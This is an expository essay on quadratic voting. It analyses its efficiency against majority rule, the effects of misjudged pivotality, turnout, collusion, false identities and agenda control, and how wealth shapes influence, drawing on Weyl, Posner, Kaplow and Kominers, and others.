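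Majority rule does better than quadratic voting when the two sides care equally. Suppose supporters are expected to outnumber opponents by ten to one and everyone has the same amount at stake. Majority rule uses the right threshold, 50%. Under quadratic voting the tie occurs at odds of √10 to 1, so the proposal needs about 76% support to pass. If the share of supporters follows a distribution that Weyl uses for such cases, it falls between 50% and 76% about 6% of the time, and the inefficiency of quadratic voting is about 3%.

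Majority rule also makes no mistakes in a large electorate if individual values are spread symmetrically around an unknown average, because the majority is then always on the side with the larger total value. When both the average and the individual differences are normally distributed, Weyl puts quadratic voting's worst inefficiency at 2.2%. This figure seems to be half what it should be, because the same calculation gives 4.4% on the scale used everywhere else, where a coin toss scores 50%.

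Weyl finds no inefficiency above 5% for quadratic voting in any of the examples, which include more than 100 variations on the town's problem. Lalley and Weyl, summarising the same work in the same month, give the figure as 10%. Neither figure is a proven limit, and the analysis rests on the conjecture that there is a single share at which the vote ties. *A Study of Quadratic Voting* (Liang, 2021) gives another example of inefficiency in large populations when voters have different information.

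Good public polls should help, since someone who has seen 1,000 other people's answers learns very little more from her own. In Weyl's examples, the inefficiency disappears as the uncertainty falls to zero, if the expected result stays the same.

Voters may also be unsure what is good for them. In one of Weyl's examples, part of each person's value is common to everybody, and each person has a weak clue about whether that part is positive or negative. Under majority rule, these clues have no effect because nobody is close enough to indifferent for a clue to change her vote. Under quadratic voting, each person can buy slightly more or fewer votes in response to her clue, and in a large electorate these adjustments together produce the right outcome. Lalley and Weyl consider this finding less robust than the others.

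### Misjudged influence

Voters can also disagree about pivotality because they are bad at estimating it. Suppose that each voter multiplies the true pivotality, p, by an error ε, which averages 1, has a standard deviation of s and is unrelated to her value, u. She then buys pεu votes instead of pu. An error shared by all voters wouldn't change the result, so only the spread of the errors matters.

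In a balanced electorate, the sum of the values has variance Nσ². The vote total divided by p is the sum of εu over all voters. This sum has variance N(1 + s²)σ², because the average of ε² is 1 + s², and its covariance with the sum of the values is Nσ². The correlation between the two sums is therefore 1/√(1 + s²).

With many voters, both sums are approximately normal with a mean of zero. For two such variables, the share of the possible gain over a coin toss that a group captures by following one instead of the other is equal to their correlation. Expected inefficiency is half of the share that it fails to capture:

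EI = 1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²)).

| Spread of the errors (s) | Expected inefficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 1 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 27.6% |

This loss doesn't shrink as the electorate grows, because the combined effect of the errors grows at the same rate as the typical total value.

If values are normally distributed around zero, majority rule's inefficiency is about 10%, and quadratic voting does worse once the spread s is above about 0.76. Weyl's working paper gives the break-even spread as 57%, but that number is s², not s. If everyone cares equally, majority rule has no inefficiency, so even small errors make quadratic voting worse.

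The working paper also gives a break-even figure of 270% for the balanced version of the referendum, which is again s², so s would be about 1.6. A more serious problem is that the paper takes majority rule's inefficiency to be 24%, using a formula that holds only if voters are equally likely to be on either side. In this electorate most voters are on the same side, and majority rule's inefficiency is about 50%. Independent errors can't make quadratic voting that inefficient, however large s is.

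Weyl considers values of s much above 1 implausible. But Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that a voter could estimate pivotality even to within a factor of ten. The damage depends on the pattern of errors. If half the voters put pivotality 100 times as high as the other half, s is still only about 0.98 and the inefficiency is about 14%, because in effect a random half of the electorate decides for everybody. If the errors instead form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, s is about 14 and the inefficiency is about 46%, because a few voters who wildly overestimate pivotality determine the result.

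Errors that differ between the two sides are much more harmful, because even a slight bias toward one side can outweigh the usual difference between the two sides' total values. Among a million voters whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, supporters who overestimated their chance of changing the outcome by just 1% would win almost every time if opponents made no error, so the vote would be no better than a coin toss. Independent errors of 25% would cause a loss of only 1.5%.

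Weyl acknowledges that errors related to voters' values could do more harm than the underdog effect, because nothing would limit them, but he does not consider such errors particularly realistic. Yet a gap of 1% is small, and two sides with different news sources and different hopes seem likely to differ by at least that much. The better defence is that a few percent makes no difference when one side clearly has more at stake.

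In lopsided electorates, overestimating the chance of changing the outcome helps to deter extremists. Weyl considers voters who perceive a small chance as roughly its cube root. They would see a one in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election as about one in 400, which is enough to justify a $10 trip to the polls for someone with $5,000 at stake. If extreme values were as common as very high incomes, this misperception would make inefficiency shrink like N^(−7/5) instead of N^(−1/2).

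### Why people vote at all

To show how little self-interest can explain turnout, Kaplow and Kominers give the example of a voter who would gain $10,000 from a change of outcome and whose pivotality is one in a million. She should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025, and her expected net gain is also $0.000025. If getting to the polls costs her $10 worth of time and trouble, she'll go only for some other reason, such as a sense of duty or wanting to tell her friends that she voted.

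This does no harm if duty and inconvenience are unrelated to what people want, because those who turn out are then a representative sample, and a sample of a large electorate is usually still large. If they are related, any result is possible, since quadratic voting can at best produce the right outcome for the people who vote. Kaplow and Kominers (2020) model large elections this way in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, where people decide whether to vote based only on the direct burdens and benefits of voting, not on their chance of changing the outcome.

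Suppose instead that people voted only when they expected to gain more than voting cost them. A voter's expected gain under quadratic voting is proportional to the square of her value. If the costs of voting are spread evenly from zero upwards, the share of people who turn out is also proportional to the square of their value. Those who turn out buy votes in proportion to their value, so the total votes from a group of a given size are proportional to the cube of its members' value. If 5% of people value a proposal at +3 and 95% value it at −1, it should fail because the total values are 15 for and 95 against, but it would pass with votes in the ratio 135 to 95.

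John Ledyard showed in 1984 that under majority rule, a voter's expected gain from voting is proportional to their value, so turnout is too, and the side with the greater total value wins. Kaplow and Kominers find the reversal interesting but not very important in practice, because in these models almost nobody votes in a large election.

People may also vote for reasons other than changing the outcome, and those reasons may affect how many votes they buy. Weyl models voters who get satisfaction from each vote in proportion to how much they care, with random differences between people. In a large electorate, this motive far outweighs the chance of changing the outcome, and the inefficiency in the balanced case follows the same formula as for misjudged influence. In another version, people care about their share of all votes. This motive weakens as the electorate grows, and the inefficiency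 is at most about s²/(4√N), or 0.25% in a town of 10,000 when s is 1.

Both versions assume that people's satisfaction rises in proportion to their values. Kaplow and Kominers think it more likely that someone who should spend $0.000025 will round up to $1 and buy one vote, however much she cares about the outcome. If everybody did this, quadratic voting would become one person, one vote.

A minority of voters could cast most of the votes by rounding up to one vote each. Suppose a random 250,000 out of a million voters do this. Kaplow and Kominers estimate that the other 750,000, if they were perfectly rational and had $10,000 at stake, would buy about 0.04 votes each, or 30,000 in total. They call this estimate a conjecture because they did not solve for the equilibrium.

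Rounding needn't erase all differences in intensity. On the street of 100, the light loses by 60 to 40 if everyone buys one vote, but wins by 80 to 60 if the supporters buy two each because they care more. Kaplow and Kominers expect some behaviour like this. Lalley and Weyl report that participants in early experiments bought too many votes, but that the number they bought was, on average, roughly proportional to their values.

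People might also make their spending, rather than their votes, proportional to how much they care. Someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbour would then spend ten times as much, which buys only about 3.2 times as many votes. Votes would be proportional to the square root of value, as they would if perfectly rational voters paid the cube of their votes.

The greater danger is that the two sides may have different ideas of a normal amount to spend. Kaplow and Kominers imagine religious leaders telling their followers to spend at least what they put on the collection plate. If that were $10, each follower would buy about 3.2 votes, while people who spent $1 would buy one. If voters on one side each spend $4 and voters on the other each spend $1, a third of the voters can tie with the other two thirds, even if everyone cares equally. Churches, parties and campaigns already influence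 who turns out, and under quadratic voting they could also influence how many votes each supporter buys.

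## Can voters gain by colluding, splitting identities or choosing what is voted on?

Ten votes cost one person 100, but two people can buy five votes each for a total of 50, and ten people can buy one each for a total of 10. Splitting a purchase equally among L people divides its cost by L. The rising price of votes therefore discourages a voter from buying many herself, but also gives her a reason to recruit others to buy them on her behalf or to create false identities.

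People who want the same result can gain by colluding, even if they care equally and already split the cost evenly, because a voter who buys alone ignores the benefit of her votes to everyone else on her side. Suppose M people agree to act in their common interest, and their values add up to U. Each serves the group best by buying votes as though her own value were U. She therefore buys pU votes, where p is pivotality, and the group buys MpU. Acting separately, the members would have bought only pU votes in total, so collusion multiplies their votes by M.

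In the vote on the street light, the supporters cast 12 votes and the 60 opponents cast 6. Suppose that nine opponents collude and pivotality stays at 0.1. Each of the nine buys 0.9 votes instead of 0.1, so the opponents cast 8.1 + 5.1 = 13.2 votes and defeat the light. The nine pay 7.29 in total, and defeating the light is worth 18 to them. With only eight colluders, the opponents would have cast 11.6 votes and lost.

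Weyl considers three obstacles to collusion: the number of people it takes, the temptation to cheat on the agreement, and the response of other voters. He assumes the worst case, in which the colluders are the most extreme voters on one side. His results differ sharply between balanced and lopsided electorates.

### How many colluders it takes

In a balanced electorate, colluders have to outweigh the ordinary variation in the total value, which grows like √N. M colluders with similar values count for about as much as M² separate voters, so a small group is enough, with a size that grows like N^(1/4) if values are bounded. With 10,001 voters whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the eight strongest opponents would normally buy about 0.7 votes between them. If they collude and nobody else suspects it, they buy about 3.9. They stop short of eight times as many because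 a close result becomes less likely as their votes add up. Expected inefficiency then rises from almost nothing to about 10%, compared with 6.7% for majority rule.

In a lopsided electorate with bounded values, two colluders can be enough to overturn the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters with values between −1 and 2, a lone opponent would have to pay 2 to overturn the lead of about 1.41 votes, which is too much for almost all opponents. Two opponents can do it by buying just over 0.71 votes each, at a cost of about 0.5 each. About 250 of the voters have values below −0.25 and would gain from doing this.

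If extreme values are as common as very high incomes, the most extreme opponent accounts for more of any pair's combined stake, so a second person adds less. Even so, Weyl estimates that three to seven colluders could do real damage in an electorate as large as California's. He concedes that this is "hardly better" than the older schemes quadratic voting is meant to improve on.

### Whether colluders keep their promises

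Each of the nine opponents of the street light has a reason to cheat. Suppose one of them secretly buys the 0.1 votes she would buy for herself instead of the 0.9 she promised. She saves 0.80, and her side's chance of winning falls by 8 percentage points, which is an expected loss to her of 0.16, so she gains 0.64 overall. Her gain is the square of the difference between the two numbers of votes, so it grows faster and faster as the coalition asks each member to buy more.

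Weyl therefore thinks that collusion is unlikely to do much harm in large balanced electorates, especially if the law forbids it and rewards members who report it. His argument assumes that members care only about their own payoffs. But people often keep promises when nobody can check, and a coalition of friends or fellow believers may hold together without enforcement.

Colluders' temptation to break their agreement does little to protect a lopsided electorate. Once the first of two colluders has bought her 0.71 votes, the second can reverse the outcome for 0.5, a quarter of what it would have cost her alone. If the second buys less, they lose the vote and the first purchase is wasted. Each therefore has a selfish reason to do her part if she trusts the other to do the same. Weyl finds that self-enforcing collusion is harder when extreme values are as common as very high incomes, because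 the weaker members must also find their own share worth paying. In the California referendum example, the group would need nearly 100 members. He suggests that such a large group would struggle to hide, since its likely members would all be rich and opinionated.

### When other voters expect collusion

The two colluders succeed because the other 998 voters buy only a few thousandths of a vote each. If those voters thought a coalition might exist, they would expect a close result more often and buy more votes.

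A short calculation shows how much this helps. Let r be the chance that a coalition forms and brings the vote close to a tie, and let q be pivotality when it does. Ordinary voters don't know whether the coalition exists, so they put pivotality at only rq, and their votes add up to about rqμN, where μ is the average value. The colluders know that they exist. If each has a value close to the minimum, −L, they buy about qM²L votes. They can match the other voters only if

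r ≤ M²L / (μN).

For M = 1, this is the 1 in 500 chance of a single extremist in the electorate of 1,000. For two colluders, it is 4 in 500, or 0.8%. A pair can win occasionally but not regularly, because if other voters expected it to win more often, they would buy too many votes for it to overcome. Winning regularly takes about 22 colluders among 1,000 voters, or about 700 among a million.

Weyl estimates that in the California referendum, an expected coalition of the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would raise inefficiency from 0.058% to about 0.5%. He also estimates that serious harm would take roughly a thousand colluders. Both estimates look too optimistic. If extreme values are as common as he assumes, his argument implies that inefficiency grows roughly as M^(5/4), where M is the number of colluders. A hundred colluders would then multiply inefficiency by about 300, to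 around 18%, and a few hundred could win regularly.

The protection also depends on what voters believe about the risk of collusion. Those who underestimate it by half still respond, but less strongly, and those who have never thought of collusion don't respond at all. A coalition in a lopsided electorate therefore has good reason to stay secret.

### False identities

One person who registers under L names pays 1/L as much for any given number of votes, so she does best to buy L times as many as she otherwise would, and she counts as L people. A coalition of M real people counts as about M² people, because each member also brings a value of her own.

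In the lopsided electorate of 1,000, about 167 people have values below −0.5, and any one of them could overturn the result with two identities if nobody expected it. If the other voters did expect it, one of them would need around 500 identities to win regularly, enough for the fake opposition to match the real net support. Weyl estimates that in California, if extreme values were as common as very high incomes, an unexpected fraud would take one or two dozen identities, while an expected fraud would take hundreds of thousands. He adds that the authorities might notice even the smaller fraud, because the person committing it would have to buy conspicuously large numbers of votes.

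The rebate gives people another reason to register more than once. On the street of 100, an invented resident who bought no votes would still receive the average of what the others paid, about 0.042, so even a person who didn't care about the light could make money by registering twice. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable list of voters at least as much as ordinary elections do.

### Collusion under the older schemes

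Clarke's scheme, VCG, charges people only if their own report changes the outcome. In the example of the gate, the supporter's value was +6 and the opponents' were −2 and −1. If the two opponents each report −100, the gate is rejected. It would still be rejected if either one of those reports were removed, so neither opponent pays anything. The supporter cannot profitably stop them, because to win she would have to report more than 200, and she would then owe 400.

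The arrangement is also stable, because neither opponent can gain by changing her report and the supporter still does best by reporting honestly, even if she knows about the plot. One person with two identities can do the same alone. A cap on reports would make this harder, but Weyl points out that a tight cap also prevents people with very large values from reporting them honestly.

Charging for expected harm doesn't solve the problem when one side is the clear favourite. If the supporters' total value is expected to be 500, two opponents can each report about −333. Either report alone would almost certainly change nothing, so each opponent's expected charge is close to zero, but together the two reports defeat the proposal.

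Under quadratic voting, colluders have to pay for every vote, and the cost grows with the lead they need to overcome. Other voters can also make collusion harder by buying more votes. These are advantages over VCG, but they don't protect voters who are unaware of the collusion.

### Is collusion a bigger problem than under majority rule?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in a blog post, *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, that collusion is a bigger problem under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting. Under ordinary voting, members of a bloc have more reason to turn out and inform themselves, but once they all vote and know which side they are on, there is little more they can do. Under quadratic voting they also have a reason to buy more votes, and it keeps getting stronger as the bloc grows. Election results would then depend much more on who is able to organise. Hanson later added a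 correction saying that larger blocs also keep gaining under ordinary voting, because their members can trade votes.

A reader replied that Hanson had it backwards, but the two are describing different effects. The reader argued that if v votes cost v^x, a higher x makes it more worthwhile to spread votes among several people, and that one person, one vote is the limit as x becomes infinite. Splitting a fixed number of votes among M people does divide the cost by M^(x − 1), which grows with x. Hanson was describing collusion, which lets M like-minded people multiply their votes by M^(1/(x − 1)), and this shrinks as x rises.

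| Price of v votes | Reduction in cost from splitting votes among ten people | Increase in votes when ten like-minded people collude |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| v² | 10 times | 10 times |
| v³ | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| v^11 | 10 billion times | 1.3 times |

Hanson is right about groups whose members already agree and care about equally strongly. If everyone votes anyway, such a group gains nothing by colluding under majority rule, but colluding under quadratic voting multiplies its votes by the number of members. The reader's point holds for a person who wants more votes than she can reasonably buy herself, because under majority rule she can get a second vote only through someone else. Weyl makes a similar point in defence of quadratic voting, and adds that under majority rule members of a bloc have less reason to cheat and other voters don't respond to the bloc.

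Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, worry most about groups in which one member has nearly all of the group's stake in the outcome. In their example, one person would gain $100 from a proposal, three would gain $1 each, and 200 would lose $1.01 each. Everyone thinks a vote has a one in 25 chance of being decisive. Acting separately, the supporters buy 2.06 votes and the opponents buy 4.04, so the proposal rightly fails. Goodman and Porter conclude that it would pass if the main supporter spread her $4 over all four supporters. By exact arithmetic, the supporters would then have about 4.001 votes, just short of the opponents' 4.04, but about eight cents more would be enough to win. If the four fully shared one another's interests, they would buy 8.24 votes.

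Campaign spending can have much the same effect without any agreement to buy votes. Suppose that each dollar spent on campaigning brings in a tenth of a vote from other supporters. A person with $100 could buy ten votes, but she would do better to spend $25 on five votes and $75 on campaigning, which adds 7.5 votes, for a total of 12.5. Goodman and Porter call this implicit collusion. Someone with less than $25 to spend gains nothing from campaigning, because buying her own votes costs less. Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting makes matters worse where concentrated interests already have too much power, and better where intense minorities have too little.

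Not everyone accepts that open coalitions are collusion. Suppose two people have $100 each and care about different causes. Separately, each can buy ten votes for her own cause. If each splits her money equally between the two causes, each cause gets about 14 votes. One may see this as ordinary politics, in which groups win support for their own cause by supporting other people's. A trade union that joins a civil rights campaign isn't deceiving or cheating anyone. But the price of votes is supposed to make the totals reflect how much people care, and the two traders have raised both totals by 41% without caring any more than before. If the union's members come to care about civil rights, however, their values have changed and their votes should too.

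Coalitions distort the result when some people are better organised than others. If every resident of the street belonged to a like-minded bloc of five, everyone would buy five times as many votes per unit of value, and the light would still win by two to one. But a company's shareholders will find it easier to organise than its scattered customers, as they already do in ordinary politics.

### Coalitions in which nobody loses

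In Weyl's model, a coalition maximises its members' total payoff, which may leave some of them worse off. Suppose one member would have bought three votes and another one vote. If they buy two each instead, their total cost falls from 10 to 8, but the second member pays 4 instead of 1. She has no reason to agree unless the first compensates her.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* proposes a stricter definition of collusion. The coalition must leave the total votes for each option unchanged, no member may pay more than before, and at least one must pay less. This is possible whenever members are on opposite sides. Suppose five people plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, which add up to 3 and cost 157. If they cancel opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3 but the cost falls to 5.

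Members on the same side can pay less by trading votes across issues. If one person plans to cast four votes on parks and one on roads, and another plans the reverse, each pays 17. If each moves one vote to the other issue, they cast three and two and pay 13 each, and each issue still receives five votes. The paper proves that such trades exist whenever preferences form a suitable cycle, and predicts that this will be true of almost any real group.

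By definition, these trades do not change the result, but they reduce payments and therefore the rebates that other voters receive. The danger is that members spend what they save on more votes, as they surely would if they had a fixed budget of voting credits with no other use.

### Secrecy and discounts

The usual remedy is a secret ballot that leaves voters unable to prove how they voted. A vote buyer then can't tell whether she got what she paid for, and a coalition member can break the agreement without being caught. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* recommends cryptographic systems that combine this secrecy with a verifiable count. Goodman and Porter note that voting by post or online weakens the secrecy, because a seller can fill in her ballot while the buyer watches.

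Quadratic voting with money also has to keep payments secret, because a receipt for 25 proves that its holder bought five votes, though not for which side. But citizens can't hold legislators to account for secret votes. Secrecy also doesn't prevent collusion between the two opponents in a lopsided electorate, who have no reason to cheat each other, or among people who keep their word.

Another approach gives less weight to votes from people who are connected. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) developed such a rule for Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that had been subsidising projects using a related formula called quadratic funding. Quadratic funding gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. The amount above the total contributions is a subsidy, calculated by adding a term for each pair of contributors. The new rule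 uses pairs of social groups instead and, for each pair, counts only contributions from people who belong to exactly one of the two groups.

The extension to voting sets the number of votes to the square root of the funding that a project would have received. Under the original formula, two people who pay 50 each generate funding of 200, which gives 14.1 votes, as in ordinary quadratic voting. If both belong only to the same group, the new rule removes the subsidy and leaves 100, which gives 10 votes. One person paying 100 would also get 10 votes, so splitting the payment gains nothing.

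Miller and colleagues give only a formula for this extension. Their interviews and simulations concern funding, and there is no proof that people would still vote in proportion to their values. Of the eight funding-round managers they interviewed, one complained that the funding rule penalised donors who had independently reached the same conclusion, and four worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

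Applying the rule also requires information about who belongs to which group. Gitcoin first hoped to use public records for this, but only about 20% of its donors had the kind it needed. It then tried grouping donors who had supported exactly the same projects, but colluders could put themselves in separate groups by giving small amounts to different projects. It finally treated the supporters of each project as a group. In a public election, such a rule would also give two citizens with the same values and payments different influence because of whom they know, which many people would find hard to accept.

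### Who decides what is voted on

Hanson mentions in passing that quadratic voting could make control of the agenda more important. One reason is the rebate, which gives each person a share of what everyone else pays for votes. Someone who doesn't care about an issue can buy no votes on it and still collect the rebate, so she gains by proposing it if other people will spend heavily.

In a large balanced electorate, the average payment is approximately

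σ / √(2πN),

where σ is the standard deviation of values. Doubling the spread of values doubles the rebate. A balanced electorate of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.87 pays about 0.011 per person. In the lopsided electorate of the same size and spread, the average payment is only about 0.000008. An indifferent proposer therefore earns over a thousand times as much from a proposal that splits the group evenly as from one that nearly everyone expects to pass, even though the second may be much better for the group.

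The same logic applies to the choice of candidates. Voters have less at stake when two candidates have similar platforms, so they spend less on votes. Someone who could choose the candidates and wanted a large rebate would pick two with sharply different platforms.

This incentive is weak in a large group. A proposer who shares in the benefits of the lopsided proposal can expect to gain far more from its passing than the 0.011 she could earn by dividing people. The incentive is strongest in a committee of three, where an indifferent proposer receives half of what the other two pay. Excluding proposers from the rebate would remove the direct motive, though they could still ask a friend to make the proposal.

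Proposals can also serve as threats. Suppose someone on the street of 100 proposes cutting down a neighbour's tree, which she values at 20. If she puts pivotality at 0.1, she buys two votes to protect it and pays 4, and each of the other residents receives about 0.04. If they repeat the proposal every month, she has to pay each time. When people vote with a limited budget of credits instead of money, repeated threats can use up a minority's credits and leave it unable to influence later decisions. The pricing rule doesn't prevent this, but a group could limit it by requiring sponsors for each proposal or a waiting period before anyone can repeat one.

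## Does it measure how much people care or how much money they have?

The values that quadratic voting adds up are amounts of money. A voter's value depends on how much the outcome matters to her, but also on how much she would miss the money. Let s be her strength of preference, meaning how much the outcome affects her wellbeing, and let b be how much an extra dollar adds to it. Her value is then

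u = s/b,

and since she buys pu votes, she buys ps/b. Two people who care equally about a proposal buy the same number of votes only if an extra dollar is worth the same to both. Lalley and Weyl's theorems concern the sum of everyone's u. The sum of everyone's s can favour the other side.

On the street of 100, the 40 supporters of the light have values of 3 and the 60 opponents have values of −1, so the light wins by 12 votes to 6. Suppose the opponents are much poorer, and an extra dollar matters four times as much to them. If b is 1 for a supporter and 4 for an opponent, their strengths of preference are 3 and 4, which add up to 120 for the light and 240 against it. By this measure the light should lose, as it would under majority rule.

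There is still a case for the light, because its supporters could compensate its opponents. Changing the outcome is worth twice a person's value, which is 6 to each supporter and 2 to each opponent. The supporters could therefore pay every opponent 2.5, at a cost of 3.75 each, and everyone would be better off than without the light, whatever a dollar is worth to each of them. Eguia and colleagues point out that if a group chose any option other than the one with the greatest total willingness to pay, some set of payments would make everybody prefer to switch to that one. But nobody has to make the payments. Without them, the opponents lose 2 each when the light goes up, and the rebate gives them back only about 0.03 more than they paid for votes. They can't use a second quadratic vote to demand compensation, because the compensation would be worth exactly as much to them as it would cost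 the supporters, and the vote would tie.

### How much difference wealth makes

Eguia and Xefteris estimate the effect of income on influence using logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much money. They compare households with incomes of $28,000 and $142,000, the 20th and 80th percentiles in the US in 2019. If the two care equally about a proposal, the richer household has about five times as much influence under the quadratic price. It pays about 26 times as much, which is about five times as large a share of its income.

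A steeper price narrows the gap. If v votes cost v⁴, the richer household has only about 1.7 times as much influence. But a household that cares five times as much as another with the same income also gets only about 1.7 times as many votes, so the steeper price reduces the effect of caring more just as much as it reduces the effect of having more money. No price list that is the same for everyone can separate the two, because a household on $28,000 that cares about five times as much as one on $142,000 is willing to pay the same amount and buys the same number of votes under any such list.

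Whether this changes the result depends on who is on each side. Suppose a fifth of a town's residents are rich, the rest are poor, and an extra dollar is worth five times as much to a poor resident as to a rich one. If the two groups have the same mix of opinions, their votes favour the same side and wealth does no harm. But suppose all the rich residents want the town to build a marina and all the poor residents oppose it.

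| How much a poor resident cares, compared with a rich one | Side that cares more in total | Quadratic voting | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 times as much | Rich | Marina | No marina (wrong) |
| Between 0.25 and 1.25 times as much | Poor | Marina (wrong) | No marina |
| More than 1.25 times as much | Poor | No marina | No marina |

If everyone in the town cares equally, the rich fifth gets its marina against the wishes of the other four fifths.

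Wealth can also do harm when it is unrelated to opinion, if the two sides are evenly matched. It has the same effect as independent errors in estimating pivotality, because it multiplies each person's strength of preference by a number unrelated to the issue. If half the voters have $28,000 and the other half $142,000, the standard deviation of this multiplier is 67% of its average. The formula for errors in estimating pivotality then gives an expected inefficiency of about 8.5%, measured in strength of preference, regardless of the electorate's size. Majority rule's inefficiency is about 10% if strengths of preference are normally distributed, so quadratic voting loses most of its advantage.

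An organiser who knew what a dollar was worth to each voter, b, could correct for this by charging v²/b. With logarithmic utility, the price would be proportional to wealth, so one vote might cost 0.1% of a voter's wealth and two votes 0.4%. People would then buy votes in proportion to s. In *Quadratic voting and the public good*, Posner and Weyl suggest prices of this kind and think they would be no harder to administer than other income-based taxes.

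It is hard to know b, because two people with the same wealth may have very different needs, and deciding how much a dollar is worth to each of them is partly a moral judgement. Wealth-based prices would also require information about the voters, and an advantage of the standard rule is that it needs none.

### The case for letting money count

In their 2015 article, Posner and Weyl accept that the rich would have more influence than under majority rule, but argue that the results would still be fairer overall. They first address the fear that the rich would vote themselves other people's money. Their example is a scheme that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. Nobody in the richest 1% would pay more than $49, the price of seven votes. The poorer half could defeat the scheme by each buying half a vote for 25 cents.

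The theory predicts different purchases, however. Each winner has 50 times as much at stake as each loser, so under proportional voting she buys 50 times as many votes. The losers outnumber the winners by 50 to 1, so the vote ties. A transfer from rich to poor would also tie, because the rule counts a dollar equally whoever has it. If collecting and distributing the money wastes any of it, the transfer should fail in either direction. This protects the poor from transfers to the rich, but it also blocks redistribution that would help them.

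Posner and Weyl reply that people support redistribution for reasons other than direct gain. Some care about the poor, and many want insurance against becoming poor themselves. Someone who had no idea what she would earn would gladly pay for that insurance. But if everyone were equally uncertain, everyone would want the same policy, and majority rule would adopt it too. People disagree about redistribution partly because they already know a lot about their own prospects. Posner and Weyl concede that if people knew their prospects exactly and voted only out of self-interest, quadratic voting would favour abolishing redistributive taxes. They think most people are somewhere between complete uncertainty and exact knowledge.

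Posner and Weyl are more persuasive about the weaknesses of majority rule. Any 51% of voters can form a coalition at the expense of the rest, and it may well be the richest 51%. They cite research on developing countries where formal benefits go mainly to the middle class and miss the poor.

The rich might also use their votes to get the public projects they like, such as marinas. Posner and Weyl answer that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, though they also cite a study finding that the wealthiest Americans tend to agree with one another. They add that the quadratic price makes it expensive for one person to dominate. If 1,000 poor people spend $1 each on one vote, a single rich opponent needs more than $1 million to outvote them. The price offers much less protection against a group of rich people who agree, since a hundred of them could outvote the same 1,000 for just over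 $100 each.

Another of their arguments is that the rich would at least have to pay for their influence, and the rebate would pass that money on. Under majority rule, a poor person who doesn't care about an issue gets nothing for staying at home. Under quadratic voting, she receives a share of what the others spend and can use it for food or clothing. But the rebate is small in large groups. In an evenly divided city of a million people whose values have a standard deviation of $10,000, the formula for the average payment gives about $4 per person. When one side is the clear favourite, the average is far lower. These small payments make quadratic voting affordable in large groups, but they also prevent it from redistributing much.

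Posner and Weyl also ask critics to compare quadratic voting with current politics. Wealthy donors already shape public projects by helping to pay for them, as they did with Central Park in New York and Millennium Park in Chicago. Quadratic voting would make this kind of influence open and give it a fixed price. The comparison helps their case only if buying votes replaces other ways of using money for influence. Under the rule, a rich person could still lobby or fund campaigns as well, and a campaign can persuade supporters to buy more votes.

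Posner and Weyl's main example, California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, shows how much a minority's protection could depend on its income. They suppose that the 4% of voters most affected would each have paid $20,000 to defeat the ban, and that the surplus of supporters among the remaining voters, about 8% of the electorate, would each have paid $6,000 to pass it. If each vote has a 0.1% chance of changing the outcome, the opponents buy ten votes each and the supporters three. For every 100 voters, the ban loses by 40 votes to 24.

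Suppose that the people in the first group had half as much money and were therefore willing to pay only half as much to stop the ban. They would buy five votes each, and the ban would pass by 24 to 20, although they cared about marriage as much as before. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that quadratic voting would not have protected a minority that was too poor. They respond that rights depend on political support under any system, and that courts mostly protect groups that belonged to the coalition that appointed the judges. This may be true, but it is a strange defence of a rule promoted mainly for protecting minorities who care a lot.

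### An equal say

Some objections would remain even if quadratic voting always produced better decisions than majority rule. Ober (2017), in *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences*, draws on the history of Greek democracy to question the use of quadratic voting in politics. In Posner and Weyl's summary, Ober argues that citizens have an equal interest in some matters, such as national defence, so a vote has no differences in intensity to measure. Ober also argues that democracy requires equal respect for every citizen, and that abandoning it could lead to civil strife. Finally, if the state sells votes, people may lose their inhibitions about buying them in other ways.

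A related objection is that when wealth is unequal, a poor citizen has less opportunity to influence the decision, whatever she thinks about it. If everyone had the same wealth, a citizen who bought few votes would have little to complain about, because she could have bought more at the same sacrifice as anyone else. If the poorest people can't spare any money at all, the effect is close to taking away their right to vote. Rich people have many informal advantages under majority rule, but their votes count the same as everyone else's.

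Posner and Weyl reply that citizens' interests differ even in national defence, since they disagree about when violence is justified and how dangerous other countries are. They also argue that formal equality can hide very unequal treatment, as it did under the American doctrine of "separate but equal", and that giving everyone one vote prevents people from expressing how strongly they feel. For local services and zoning, they see no reason to rule out a role for wealth, since societies already reward people for accumulating it. They are more cautious about its role in decisions on constitutions and redistribution.

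These replies make a good case that political equality takes more than equal votes, but they don't show that political equality is compatible with selling votes to people who have very different amounts of money. A permanent minority that is also poor would do badly under either one-person-one-vote or quadratic voting.

By 2023, Lalley and Weyl had joined Eguia and three others in taking a more modest position. They note that their money-based mechanism conflicts with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that economic power should not bring political power. They decline to propose it as democracies' main way of combining citizens' preferences on ideological questions. They consider their results more relevant to large groups whose members care about money in roughly the same way, such as shareholders or the 300,000 firms in the US Chamber of Commerce. For a firm deciding a business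 matter, willingness to pay is much closer to what the vote ought to measure.

### Equal budgets of voice credits

The main alternative is to give every voter the same number of voice credits, which can only be used to buy votes on a list of issues. Critics who object to selling votes for money have generally been much friendlier to this version. It resembles Hylland and Zeckhauser's 1980 scheme, in which citizines use points to ask for more or less of several public goods. The squares of a citizen's requests add up to the same total for everyone, and the group keeps adjusting the amounts of the goods until requests for more and less cancel out.

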